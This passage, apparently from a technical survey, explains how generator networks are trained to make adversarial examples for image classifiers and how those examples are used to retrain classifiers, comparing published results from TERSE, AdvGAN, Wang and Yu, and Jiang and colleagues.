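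The example also shows that the synthesiser sometimes fails because the budget ε is too small. The score can fall by at most ε × (2 + 1), so with ε = 0.2 it cannot go below 0.2, and no synthesiser could make the classifier wrong on this input.

### Training without a discriminator

Baluja and Fischer's Adversarial Transformation Networks use only two terms:

$$\beta\,\|x'-x\|_2 \;+\; \big\|f(x') - r(f(x),t)\big\|_2$$

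The first loss term keeps the altered image close to the original. The second pushes the classifier's output on the altered image towards an edited version of its output on the clean image. The function r makes this edit by setting the probability of the target class t to 1.5 times the highest probability, then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the target is 7, and the classifier's output on a clean image of a 3 is 0.7 for "3", 0.2 for "8" and 0.1 for "7". The edited output is about 0.54 for "7", 0.36 for "3" and 0.10 for "8".

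Keeping the other classes in the same order is meant to discourage unnecessary changes. The method needs no labels, because it uses the classifier's output. It also has no discriminator, so only β keeps the image close to the original. With the smallest of the three MNIST synthesisers, success rose from 69.1% to 84.1% and then 95.9% as β fell from 0.010 to 0.005 and then 0.001, but the digits resembled the originals less.

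On ImageNet photographs, one synthesiser produced only a change to add to the image, and another redrew the whole image. Redrawing fooled the classifier more often and gave more varied results, but it lost fine detail because the networks could not reproduce sharp edges.

The examples were also closely tied to one classifier. On MNIST, a synthesiser succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier it was trained against, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. One of those four differed from the original only in its random starting weights. Training a synthesiser against three classifiers at once raised its success on the two left out of its training, from 15.7% to 34.7% on one and from 28.9% to 64.1% on the other. Summing the losses from several frozen classifiers is a simple way to get examples that depend less on any one network.

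### What the synthesiser takes as input

The synthesiser usually takes an image as input and is then an encoder-decoder network. Its first layers shrink the image to a coarse grid of features, its middle layers process them, and its last layers enlarge the result to full size. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) contrasts this design with synthesisers that receive only random noise and make patterns that can be added to any image. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes a design in which the noise is fixed, so the synthesiser learns only one pattern.

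Patterns made without seeing the image can still fool undefended classifiers on most images. Mopuri and colleagues turned ten random numbers into a pattern that changes each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels. Across seven ImageNet classifiers, these patterns changed the predicted label on 78% to 96% of test images.

Wang and Yu compared different inputs on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/256. They trained each synthesiser against an undefended classifier, then tried the results on other networks. In a further experiment they trained new synthesisers directly against a PGD-trained classifier. The figures give the accuracy left after the attack:

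| Synthesiser's input | Undefended classifier used in training | Separately trained undefended copy | PGD-trained classifier not used in training | PGD-trained classifier used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 91.59% | 90.54% | 75.71% | 75.30% |
| Image, wide network | 6.08% | 14.74% | 75.52% | 71.26% |
| Image, narrow network | 31.07% | 41.40% | 74.56% | 72.74% |
| Random noise | 45.27% | 58.68% | 75.02% | 74.13% |
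| Label only | 11.17% | 23.29% | 74.78% | 70.15% |

The wide network has eight times as many filters per layer as the narrow one, and the extra filters improve its result against the undefended classifier by 25 points. More surprisingly, the label-only synthesiser nearly matches the wide image network, even though it doesn't receive the image and so amounts, after training, to ten fixed patterns, one for each class. It has the advantage of being given the correct class, which the image networks have to infer. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the input, because the label-only and noise networks also differ in width.

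Examples made for the undefended classifier had little effect on the PGD-trained one, with those from the wide network lowering its accuracy by only 0.2 points. Even synthesisers trained directly against the PGD-trained classifier lowered its accuracy by at most 5 points, whereas ten-step PGD lowered it from 75.30% to 41.16%. Many damaging changes were therefore possible within the budget, but the synthesisers failed to learn them. A synthesiser that looks almost as strong as PGD on an ordinary classifier can be far weaker than PGD on a robust one, which is the kind of classifier that retraining is meant to produce.

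Xie and colleagues' results look better for the learned attack. At a budget of 15/255 on CIFAR-10, AdvGAN fooled an undefended VGG16 network on 97.1% of images, compared with 90.5% for a ten-step gradient attack. On a ResNet34, the gradient attack did better, with 91.8% to AdvGAN's 86.9%. Their own synthesiser, which builds up the change in five small steps, did slightly better than AdvGAN on both networks. But a well-tuned gradient attack should leave very little accuracy on an undefended network at that budget. Wang and Yu's PGD left 1.32% at about half that budget. Some of the learned attack's advantage on VGG16 is therefore probably due to the weakness of the gradient attack it was compared with.

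Baluja and Fischer also gave their synthesiser the classifier's internal activations as input, which made little difference to its success. Lee and colleagues gave theirs the classifier's gradient.

### When realism and error conflict

Synthesisers that create whole new images face a harder problem than those that slightly alter real ones. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, trained a class-conditional GAN with its usual realism loss plus a loss for fooling a fixed classifier. During training, they measured the cosine of the angle between the two losses' gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way, −1 when they point in opposite directions, and close to 0 for random directions in a network this large. When training started from random weights, the cosine moved towards −1, meaning that each step that made the images more misleading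 also made them less realistic, and vice versa.

They used three remedies together. The first was to train the GAN for realism alone before adding the attack loss. The search then starts among realistic images, and the gradients of the two losses conflict much less.

The second was to stop rewarding images that are already good enough. A plain sum of the losses keeps pushing a misclassified image to become more misclassified. Dunn and colleagues multiply the two losses after passing each through a function s:

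$$L = s(l_{\text{real}})\cdot s(l_{\text{attack}}-\kappa),\qquad s(l)=\begin{cases}1+e^{l} & l\le 0\\ 2+l & l>0\end{cases}$$

The attack loss is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class, and κ, set to 0, adjusts where the reward starts to shrink. The slope of s is 1 when the correct class leads by 3 but only 0.05 when it trails by 3, and the attack gradient shrinks accordingly.

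*Customizing an Adversarial Example Generator with Class-Conditional GANs* (Tsai, 2018) uses a simpler version that ignores the attack loss for any image that already fools the classifier. Without this rule, 1s and 7s meant to be misclassified as 2s grew spots at their ends and began to look like real 2s. Tsai's synthesiser fooled a PGD-trained MNIST classifier 64.2% of the time, but some of those successes may be digits that really had changed class, because the paper supports its claim that the digits kept their labels with sample images rather than a labelling study.

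Dunn and colleagues' third remedy was to apply the combined loss only at randomly chosen steps and train for realism alone at the rest. In their main MNIST experiments, they used the combined loss one time in ten. Before they added this remedy, the share of misclassified images quickly rose to almost 100% and the images became noticeably unrealistic.

People then labelled the images that fooled a classifier with a mathematical guarantee against small pixel changes. In the untargeted attack, where any wrong classification counts as a success, they gave 80% of the images the intended label. The figure was 90% for images that fooled an ordinary classifier, perhaps because the synthesiser did not have to distort the digits as much. At 80%, one in five stored examples would have a wrong or doubtful label, so the output needs filtering before it is used for training.

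The labels were worse when the misclassified images came from an ordinary GAN without the attack training. Only 66% of those images kept the intended label. An ordinary GAN rarely produces images that a good classifier misclassifies, and a large share of the ones it does produce are probably malformed digits.

People could still often tell that the images were artificial. When asked to pick out the generated digit from among nine real ones, they failed about half the time, but they would have failed 90% of the time if it had been perfectly realistic. On ImageNet, Dunn and colleagues adapted BigGAN, a large pretrained generator, and it fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time within 40 gradient steps. When the attacks targeted a particular class, the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality and variety, typically fell from 70 to 12. A high success rate after so little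 training is therefore a reason to check the images before treating the attack as a success.

### Signs that training has gone wrong

A synthesiser can find one effective change and apply it to every input. When Baluja and Fischer trained one to make the classifier label ImageNet photographs as soccer balls, it added nearly the same ghostly piece of a ball to the corner of every image. A classifier retrained on such examples may learn only to ignore that pattern.

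Mopuri and colleagues discourage repetition with a diversity loss. They add two different patterns to the same image and reward the synthesiser when the classifier's outputs differ. They measure variety by counting how many of ImageNet's 1,000 labels account for 95% of the classifier's predictions on altered images. On a ResNet-50, raising the weight of the diversity loss from 0.1 to 1 increased the count from 253 to 315 labels and weakened the attack only slightly, with the share of changed predictions falling from 89.0% to 86.6%. Raising the weight to 10 increased the count to 348 labels but reduced the share of changed predictions to 76.3%.

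Label counts can miss repetition, because the same pattern may cause different mistakes on different images. Subtracting the originals from a few dozen altered images and viewing the changes side by side can help reveal it.

Sudden near-total success against the classifier and visible artefacts are both warnings that the synthesiser is producing unrealistic images. Baluja and Fischer saw checkerboard patterns from deconvolution layers, which enlarge an image by spreading each value over a patch of pixels. Resizing the image and then applying ordinary convolutions removed the pattern, but the results were smoother than the originals. If the whole image is losing realism, the developer can give the discriminator more weight or apply the attack loss less often.

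When the synthesiser's loss stops improving, the classifier may be robust at the chosen perturbation budget, or the synthesiser may be stuck. Running PGD on the same frozen classifier with the same budget helps distinguish the two. If PGD does much more damage, as in Wang and Yu's experiment, the synthesiser is the problem. They found that a synthesiser could seem unable to improve when further steps would still have strengthened it, and they took five gradient steps on each batch when training it together with a classifier. Widening the synthesiser's network or giving it the correct label as an extra input may also help.

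A synthesiser can overfit, giving good results only on its training images. Mopuri and colleagues' patterns for a ResNet-152 changed 61.5% of predictions on test images when the synthesiser was trained on 1,000 images, 87.2% with 10,000 and 91.2% with 50,000. They held out 1,000 images and stopped training when performance on those peaked. The same precaution suits a synthesiser whose output will be used to retrain the classifier, especially if it will later alter images it has not seen.

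## Offline retraining in rounds

In the offline schedule, the developer retrains the classifier in rounds. In each round, the developer trains the synthesiser against the frozen classifier and adds the hard examples whose labels are still correct to a store, usually called a cache. The developer then retrains the classifier on a mixture of real images and cached examples. The new classifier can serve as the frozen target for another round.

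The developer has to decide when to stop the synthesiser, which examples to keep, how to mix them with real data, whether to fine-tune the classifier or train it from scratch, and how many rounds to run. Published studies make different choices and rarely compare the options.

### A worked case: TERSE on handwritten digits

Tripathi, Chandra and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Generate Synthetic Data via Compositing*, built TERSE, which makes training images by pasting cut-out objects onto backgrounds. Its synthesiser takes an object and a background and outputs six numbers, which set the object's rotation, shear, position (two numbers) and scale (two numbers). The schedule is offline, although Tripathi and colleagues say that the synthesiser and classifier train "in lockstep". Each trains for a long stretch while the other stays frozen, and the hard examples go into a cache.

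Their first test used AffNIST, which consists of MNIST digits with random rotations, shears, shifts and changes of scale. A classifier trained only on ordinary MNIST digits gets about 17% of AffNIST right. The paper's *Supplementary Material* describes each round. The synthesiser trains until it has found 500 hard examples of every digit, where an example counts as hard if

$$p_{\text{wrong}} - p_{\text{right}} > 0.05$$

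Here p_right is the probability the classifier assigns to the correct digit, and p_wrong is the highest probability it assigns to any other digit. A 4 that scores 0.41 for "4" and 0.48 for "9" goes into the cache, but one that scores 0.44 and 0.47 does not, even though the classifier gets both wrong. The classifier then trains for 30 epochs (passes over the data) on the MNIST training set plus the cache.

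The cache collects hard examples throughout the synthesiser's training. This probably makes them more varied, since the synthesiser applies different transformations as it learns. In later rounds the synthesiser needed more epochs to produce the 500 hard examples per digit, because the classifier had become harder to fool.

The classifier reached roughly 90% accuracy on AffNIST with about 12,000 synthesised images, but needed 25,000 random AffNIST training images to reach the same accuracy. With 5,000 images, it reached about 80% using synthesised images and 40% using random ones. In a separate comparison using a deeper classifier, TERSE reached an error rate of 0.99%, compared with 1.52% for the best earlier method.

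The saving is smaller than it looks, because training a synthesiser takes compute, whereas randomly transforming digits takes almost none. Tripathi and colleagues also limited the synthesiser to the range of transformations used to create AffNIST. That makes the comparison fair, but the rise from 17% depended on knowing how the test images would vary.

### TERSE on photographs

For person detection, the classifier was SSD, a network that draws boxes around objects and labels them. The synthesiser pasted people cut from one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another, using feedback from a discriminator to make the composites realistic. In each of five rounds, the synthesiser trained for 1,000 batches of 16 images and then produced 100 more batches. The developers kept the composites in which SSD gave the person a probability below 0.5 and added them to the training data, and SSD and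 the discriminator then trained for 3 epochs.

The results depend on how closely a predicted box has to match the true one. The usual measure of overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Average precision (AP) is higher when a detector finds more of the people with fewer false alarms, and a detection counts as correct only if its overlap exceeds the stated threshold.

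| Overlap required | Original SSD | Random pasting | Context-guided pasting | TERSE without discriminator | TERSE with discriminator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 78.93 | 76.65 | 76.81 | 79.61 | 79.53 |
| 0.6 | 69.61 | 66.88 | 66.91 | 70.39 | 70.67 |
| 0.7 | 52.97 | 52.12 | 50.21 | 53.71 | 54.50 |
| 0.8 | 29.54 | 28.82 | 28.14 | 31.96 | 32.22 |

All the pasting methods used the same people and backgrounds and produced the same number of images. The two that didn't target SSD's weaknesses made it worse, while TERSE improved it. Most of the improvement is at the strictest threshold, so retraining mainly made the boxes fit better and did less to help SSD find people it had missed. Random pasting also supplies exact boxes, but its AP at 0.8 fell, so exact boxes alone don't explain the improvement.

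In early rounds, the composites fooled SSD mostly by putting people in odd or unrealistic settings. After fine-tuning, SSD's remaining mistakes on real photographs involved people who were small, lying down or largely hidden, and the synthesiser's next composites showed people who were small, horizontal or cut off. This is the desired behaviour, although the evidence is a handful of selected pictures.

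On GMU Kitchen, a set of photographs of 11 packaged products, TERSE raised the mean AP of another detector, Faster R-CNN, from 86.3 to 89.8. Random pasting alone reached 88.8, so the learned synthesiser added only about one of the 3.5 points. The hardest product, a Red Bull can, gained the most. Its AP rose from 58.6 to 65.4 with random pasting and to 69.2 with TERSE.

All of these are gains in accuracy on ordinary test images. Tripathi and colleagues did not test the retrained networks against an attacker. In the digit experiments, the synthesiser took longer to fill its quota of hard examples in later rounds but still filled it, which is one indirect sign of how an attack might go.

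### Blending artefacts and other details that mattered

When TERSE pastes an object into an image, it slightly blends the object's edge with the background. In a composite, this blended edge always surrounds a person, so SSD can learn to detect the edge instead of the person. It would then do very well on composites without improving on real photographs, which have no such edges. The discriminator can also use these edges to tell whether an image is real.

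Tripathi and colleagues prevent this by putting the same edges where there is no person. They copy a piece of background in the shape of a random person's outline from one image, then paste it into the background of another with the same blending method. If blended edges surround people and pieces of background equally often, an edge doesn't indicate whether there is a person inside it.

An earlier method, Cut-Paste-Learn, used five kinds of blending so that the detector could not rely on any one of them. Tripathi and colleagues object that a large enough network could learn all five. Each kind would also have to pass gradients to the synthesiser, which limits the kinds that can be used. *Image Compositing for Segmentation of Surgical Tools without Manual Annotations* (2021) calls blending artefacts a recurrent problem in compositing, and its training images include irrelevant objects blended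 in alongside the surgical tools.

Tripathi and colleagues added their refinements one at a time and measured SSD after each:

| Refinement added | AP at 0.5 overlap | AP at 0.8 overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.02 | 29.64 |
| Removing faulty outlines of people | 79.13 | 30.72 |
| Dropout in the synthesiser | 79.02 | 30.80 |
| Blended patches in the background | 79.34 | 31.25 |
| Equal numbers of real and synthetic images | 79.61 | 31.96 |
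| Discriminator | 79.53 | 32.22 |

Without the refinements, the synthesiser improved AP at 0.8 by only about 0.1 over the original SSD, so nearly all of TERSE's gain on this task depends on details that are easy to leave out. The largest single gain, 1.08 points, came from removing faulty outlines of people, which the developers identified by eye. In about 10% of the source images, the outline disagreed with the labelled box. Mixing real and synthetic images equally added 0.71 points, and the background patches added 0.45. The table gives no spread over repeated runs, so the smaller gains could be chance. Adding the refinements in a different order might also change how much each one appears to contribute.

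### Choosing the settings for a round

**When to stop the synthesiser.** TERSE uses a quota of hard examples for digits and a fixed number of steps for photographs. With a quota, the number of attempts adapts to the classifier. Finding 500 hard examples takes about 2,500 attempts if 20% of the synthesiser's outputs are hard, and 25,000 if 2% are, so the number of attempts also measures progress. But a quota may never fill. When Dunn and colleagues collected examples for their labelling study, they allowed 100 seconds for each pair of intended digit and wrong answer, and found no 0 that the classifier read as a 1. A quota therefore needs a time limit, and a class that runs out of time can contribute fewer examples.

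Weaker examples can be better for retraining than very strong ones. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues retrained a classifier on universal perturbations, which are fixed patterns that change the classifier's answer on most images. For each training image, they scaled the pattern down to the smallest strength that still fooled the classifier. They found that this caused less overfitting than adding every pattern at full strength.

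Some images fool the classifier only because it has never seen a generator's output. *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data* (2026) therefore makes sure the classifier is accurate on both real data and ordinary generated data before training an attack generator against it. Failures are then more likely to reflect real weaknesses.

TERSE keeps the examples from every round, as do Dunn and colleagues. Keeping only the newest examples saves storage, but the classifier may forget what it learned earlier and become vulnerable to old attacks again.

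A growing cache of generated examples can far outnumber the real images. Adding 80,000 examples per round to MNIST's 60,000 real ones, as Dunn and colleagues did, would leave the real images making up about 2.4% of the data after 30 rounds. Drawing half of every batch from the real data and half from the cache keeps the proportion fixed as the cache grows. TERSE's ablation supports an equal mixture, but only for one detector, and it included no other ratios.

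**Fine-tuning or training from scratch.** TERSE fine-tunes the existing classifier, as do the retraining experiments with universal perturbations described below, mainly because this takes less training time. If training a detector from scratch takes 100 epochs, doing so five times takes 500, whereas TERSE's five rounds of fine-tuning take 15. Training from scratch might move the classifier further from its old weaknesses, but none of these studies compares the two approaches.

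The same choice arises for the synthesiser. Dunn and colleagues start each round by resetting theirs to its pretrained state, from before it learned to attack. This requires extra training but stops damage to the images from building up over the rounds.

**How many rounds to run.** TERSE used five rounds for person detection. Its best digit result took many more, since the learning rate dropped only after 100 iterations of training the two networks. If the goal is accuracy, a sensible rule is to stop when results on real validation images stop improving. If the goal is robustness, the developer needs to test the latest classifier against a new attack.

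### Attacking the retrained classifier again

A classifier that correctly classifies all the stored examples may have learned only those examples. Testing for this requires a new attack made against the retrained classifier. The studies below mostly measure attacks by their fooling rate, the share of test images whose predicted label the attack changes.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues ran such a test before anyone had trained a synthesiser for universal perturbations. They computed ten patterns by direct search and fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier for five epochs, adding one of them to each training image with probability one half. A newly computed pattern fooled the original classifier on 93.7% of images and the retrained one on 76.2%. After a second round with ten new patterns, the rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

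Mopuri, Uppala and Babu (2018), in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, repeated the experiment with a learned synthesiser. It turns random numbers into universal perturbations and trains without any real photographs, using images that the researchers optimise until the classifier confidently assigns them to a chosen class. They fine-tuned the classifier for two epochs on an equal mixture of clean and altered images:

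| Test | Fooling rate |
|---|---|
| Original synthesiser, original classifier | 75.28% |
| Original synthesiser, retrained classifier | 62.51% |
| Retrained synthesiser, retrained classifier | 68.72% |

Testing only with the original synthesiser would suggest a gain of 12.8 points. Retraining the synthesiser reduced that gain to 6.6 points. The researchers repeated the cycle several times and concluded that it did not make the classifier significantly more robust.

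Adding a diversity loss to the synthesiser may not be enough to make retraining work. In their work on NAG, a synthesiser with such a loss, Mopuri and colleagues argued that adversarial training works better when the examples are diverse and cover the whole space of attacks. But retraining achieved little in *Ask, Acquire, and Attack*, even though its synthesiser also had a diversity loss, with the same weight as its fooling loss.

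Both experiments retrained only briefly, for two and five epochs a round, so they do not show that universal perturbations are impossible to defend against. *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) reports robust classifiers from training the perturbation and the classifier together, using about twice the computation of ordinary training. This suggests that the weakness in the two experiments was the schedule or the amount of training.

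### Thirty rounds against an unrestricted synthesiser

Dunn and colleagues retrained much more heavily. Their synthesiser creates whole new digits, so no perturbation budget limits it. In each round it trained for 5,000 steps against the current classifier and then produced 80,000 examples for the cumulative pool. The classifier trained on the entire pool 30 times, until it classified almost all of the examples correctly.

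Each time the synthesiser trained against the latest classifier, its success rate climbed to more than 80%, both in the first few rounds and 30 rounds in. The classifier could learn to handle attacks it had already seen, but the synthesiser kept producing new ones. Dunn and colleagues think it unlikely that an unrestricted synthesiser would ever run out of new attacks.

They also trained the same kind of classifier against the method of Song and colleagues, which searches for misleading inputs to a generator whose weights never change. Adversarial training quickly succeeded against this method. The contrast suggests that retraining can protect a classifier from what a fixed generator can produce, but not from an attacker who can retrain the generator.

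Wrong labels may account for part of the 80%, since a fifth of the images in the separate labelling study did not match their intended label. The retraining experiment applied the attack loss at four in ten steps, and applying it more often tends to make the images less realistic. If a fifth of the labels were wrong, each round would add 16,000 mislabelled examples to the pool, and some of the synthesiser's later "successes" would be digits that the classifier had read correctly. Labelling a sample of images from the first and thirtieth rounds would show how much this matters.

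### Two results that look better for retraining

Thakur, Ding and Li reached a more favourable conclusion in *Evaluating a Simple Retraining Strategy as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They tested a learned attack called Generative Adversarial Perturbations (GAP), whose generator turns a fixed noise pattern into a universal perturbation. On CIFAR-10, GAP fooled the original classifier on 82% of images. After retraining with 50,000 altered images added to the 50,000 real ones, the fooling rate was 13%, and clean accuracy hardly changed. Adding only 9,000 altered images reduced the rate to 26%. On TinyImageNet, the rate fell from 92% to between 22% and 24%.

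They put FGSM through the same procedure, along with DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack, which both search for the smallest change that will fool the classifier. These are the CIFAR-10 results with 50,000 altered images:

| Attack | Fooling rate before retraining | Error on stored attack images after retraining | Fooling rate when attacked again |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 82% | 8.91% | 13% |
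| FGSM | 92.82% | 9.76% | 44.72% |
| DeepFool | 99% | 9.87% | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 9.20% | 99% |

The classifier learned the stored images about equally well in all four cases, yet the new attacks ranged from weak to almost always successful. Error on stored examples is therefore close to useless as a measure of robustness. (The two figures of 99% do not prove that retraining achieved nothing, since those attacks can make a larger change when a small one fails.)

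Thakur and colleagues explain that DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner succeed again because these attacks have access to the retrained classifier's gradients. They class GAP as a black-box attack, without that access. But a generator of this kind normally learns from the target's gradients, which is why Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, assume white-box access. Thakur and colleagues describe training the generator against the original classifier and mention no further training against the retrained one. The 13% therefore most likely shows that the classifier had learned to withstand the old generator. The comparable figure from Mopuri, Uppala and Babu is the 62.51% they measured before retraining their synthesiser, rather than the 68.72% they measured after.

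In *AdvFoolGen*, Ding, Thakur and Li (2020) also present a synthesiser meant to keep fooling a classifier after it is retrained. It combines a photograph with random noise to produce a visibly distorted version, which it pushes towards the two classes that the classifier ranks as least likely. Its images fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier 68.5% to 78.4% of the time before retraining and 27.3% to 58.1% of the time afterwards. The paper reports much lower rates for older attacks, including 9.87% for DeepFool and 8.91% for GAP.

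Those lower rates do not come from new attacks. All four that can be compared with the study by Thakur and colleagues are identical to its error rates on stored images. In that study, attacking again with DeepFool raised the error rate from 9.87% to 99%. The table therefore makes the older attacks look far weaker against retraining than they are.

In AdvFoolGen, a classifier retrained with the original labels got only about 25% of the distorted images right. AdvFoolGen therefore put all of these images into a new eleventh class and counted any image that the classifier placed elsewhere as having fooled it. Under this rule, a distorted cat that the classifier still correctly calls a cat counts as a successful attack. In effect, the retraining taught the classifier to detect one synthesiser's output, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 92.4% to about 88%.

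The researchers also did not retrain the synthesiser against the retrained classifier. They drew attack images from different epochs of its original training, and found that a classifier trained on one epoch's images could still misclassify another's. Adding images from more epochs significantly lowered accuracy on both the distorted images and the ordinary ones, even though this finding is a reason to fill a cache from several stages of the synthesiser's training, as TERSE does.

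## Online training of both networks together

In the online schedule, the classifier is frozen only while the synthesiser updates, usually for one to five gradient steps. The classifier then trains on the synthesiser's newest output, so its weights have changed slightly by the synthesiser's next update. The developer doesn't need to cache synthetic examples or divide training into rounds. But the synthesiser never finishes training against any one version of the classifier, so it may be too weak to improve the classifier much. Most of the techniques in this section are meant to keep the synthesiser strong.

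The two networks need separate optimisers. The developer should clear the classifier's gradients after each synthesiser step, because the backward pass can leave gradients on the classifier's weights that would distort the classifier's next update.

### Wang and Yu's algorithm

Wang and Yu train both networks on a single objective:

$$F(\theta,\phi)=\sum_i L(\theta,x_i,y_i)\;+\;\lambda\sum_i L\big(\theta,\;x_i+\varepsilon\, G_\phi(x_i),\;y_i\big)$$

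Training adjusts the classifier's weights θ to minimise F and the synthesiser's weights φ to maximise it. The first sum is the loss on clean images and the second is the loss on altered ones. The synthesiser affects only the second sum. Wang and Yu set λ to 1, so the two sums count equally.

Both networks start from random weights, with no pretraining. For each batch of 64 images, the algorithm runs as follows:

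1. Hold θ fixed and compute the gradient of F with respect to φ.
2. Move the synthesiser uphill: φ ← φ + η_G ∇_φF, where η_G is its learning rate.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 on the same batch until the synthesiser has taken five steps.
4. Hold φ fixed and move the classifier downhill on F plus a penalty: θ ← θ − η_D ∇_θ[F + (γ/2)‖∇_φF‖²], with γ = 0.01.
5. Draw the next batch.

On CIFAR-10 this loop runs 200,000 times, so the synthesiser takes a million steps, or five per iteration. On MNIST, Wang and Yu found that training the synthesiser even more made the classifier more robust, and they used 25 synthesiser steps for each classifier update.

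### Why the synthesiser needs extra steps

When each network took one step at a time, the classifier overpowered the synthesiser. This is probably partly because cross-entropy gives the synthesiser very little gradient once the classifier is confident of the correct label. The classifier also has the easier task, since it only has to handle the synthesiser's current perturbations, while the synthesiser has to find new ones.

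Taking all five steps on one batch, rather than on five different batches, lets the synthesiser find damaging changes more directly for the images the classifier is about to train on.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes the same danger in a different setting. Its method keeps one set of adversarial perturbations from batch to batch and improves it with three optimiser steps on each. This takes little compute, but the main optimiser could trap the perturbations at a poor local optimum, which would make the adversarial loss useless. For evaluation, the method therefore restarts the perturbations on every batch and takes more steps. Evaluating a classifier only against the synthesiser it trained with carries the same risk.

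### How the penalty damps zigzagging

Even when the two networks are well matched, their updates can go in circles. Jiang and colleagues illustrate this with a small game in which one player chooses x to minimise the product xy and the other chooses y to maximise it. We can treat x as the classifier's only weight and y as the synthesiser's. The game has a resting point at x = 0, y = 0, where neither player can gain by changing only their own variable.

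If they start at x = 1, y = 0, the synthesiser raises y because x is positive. The classifier then lowers x below zero because y is positive. With x negative, the synthesiser lowers y, and the pair keeps circling the resting point without getting closer.

Wang and Yu's penalty breaks this cycle. The synthesiser's gradient in the game is x, so the penalty adds γx²/2 to the classifier's loss and pulls x towards zero, where the synthesiser has nothing to gain. With alternating steps of size 0.1 and no penalty, the pair is still 0.98 from the resting point after 100 rounds. With γ = 0.5 it is 0.07 away. (A weight of 0.01 would do very little in this game, but gradients in a real network have a different scale.)

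For real networks, computing the penalty's gradient exactly means backpropagating twice. Wang and Yu found an approximation faster:

$$\nabla_\theta\left[\frac{F(\theta,\phi+hv)-F(\theta,\phi)}{h}\right],\qquad v=\nabla_\phi F$$

They set h to a tenth of the synthesiser's learning rate. The expression in brackets measures how quickly the loss would rise if the synthesiser took a small step along its gradient. The classifier therefore learns to lower both its current loss and the amount by which the synthesiser's next step would raise it. At an equilibrium the synthesiser's gradient is zero, so the penalty does not change the solution.

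These training details seemed to matter more than the synthesiser's design. Wang and Yu tried synthesisers that received the image, random noise or only the label, and the resulting classifiers differed by at most about four points under PGD.

### Giving the synthesiser the classifier's gradient

Jiang and colleagues reached a different conclusion about the synthesiser's input. They call their method learning to learn, because the synthesiser replaces an attack algorithm such as PGD and learns how to attack. The synthesiser's output passes through a tanh scaled by ε, as in Wang and Yu's design, but the classifier trains only on altered images. They compared three synthesisers.

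The simplest generator receives only the image x and outputs a change δ = g(x). The gradient version also receives the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. FGSM uses only the sign of this gradient, but a network can learn a better way to use the gradient.

The two-step version applies the same network twice, with a fresh gradient the second time:

$$\delta^{(0)}=g_\phi\big(x,\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

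$$\delta=\Pi_\varepsilon\Big(\delta^{(0)}+g_\phi\big(x^{(0)},\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(0)},y)\big)\Big),\qquad x^{(0)}=x+\delta^{(0)}$$

Π brings the total change back within the budget. This imitates two steps of PGD. Jiang and colleagues stopped at two because training must backpropagate through every step.

Each batch in the gradient version needs three forward passes. The classifier processes the clean images to obtain the pixel gradients, the synthesiser uses the images and gradients to produce the changes, and the classifier processes the altered images to give the loss. Training then updates the synthesiser's weights to raise that loss and the classifier's weights to lower it. The networks have separate learning-rate schedules, a technique borrowed from GAN training. The classifier's rate falls during training, while the synthesiser's stays constant.

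The table gives results for a large CIFAR-10 classifier with a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. The times are for one epoch on a single graphics card.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | – | – | – | – | 106.5 |
| PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | – | – | 1,310.8 |
| Image only | 94.53% | 0.01% | – | – | 293.7 |
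| Image and gradient | 85.84% | 51.17% | 47.72% | 53.5% | 617.5 |
| Two gradient steps | 85.35% | 54.32% | 52.12% | 57.07% | 805.1 |

Under the 20-step attack, the two-step synthesiser is 7.3 points more accurate than PGD training, but its clean accuracy is about two points lower. Jiang and colleagues took the PGD figures from Mądry and colleagues instead of training that classifier themselves, so other differences in training could explain some of the gap. The advantage also appears in their CIFAR-100 experiment, which is a fairer test because they trained the PGD baseline too. Robust accuracy was 23.75% with PGD training, 28.67% with the gradient synthesiser and 31.03% with the two-step one. Clean accuracy, in the same order, was 62.68%, 62.18% and 60.95%.

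### Why the gradient input matters

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure of the image-only version to unstable training and to missing information about the classifier. An image-only synthesiser holds all its information about the classifier in its own weights, which become out of date whenever the classifier changes, whereas a synthesiser that receives the gradient can adjust to the change immediately.

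The two-feature classifier from the earlier worked example shows the difference. Its weights were (2, −1), and with a budget of 0.3 the most damaging change to a positive input was (−0.3, +0.3), which lowered the score by 0.9. Suppose an update changes the classifier's second weight from −1 to +1. An image-only synthesiser still outputs (−0.3, +0.3), which now lowers the score by only 0.3. A synthesiser that has learned to follow the sign of the loss gradient switches to (−0.3, −0.3) before its own weights change, and still lowers the score by 0.9.

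The gradient input also makes the synthesiser effective at attacking robust classifiers, unlike Wang and Yu's networks, which took only the image as input. The classifier trained with the two-step synthesiser had 52.71% accuracy under that synthesiser's attack and 52.12% under 100-step PGD. The classifier trained with the gradient synthesiser had 49.68% and 47.72%, respectively.

The 0.01% for the image-only version is still surprising, since a classifier trained with Wang and Yu's image-only synthesiser reached 44.28% accuracy under ten-step PGD. The five steps per batch and the penalty may explain part of the difference.

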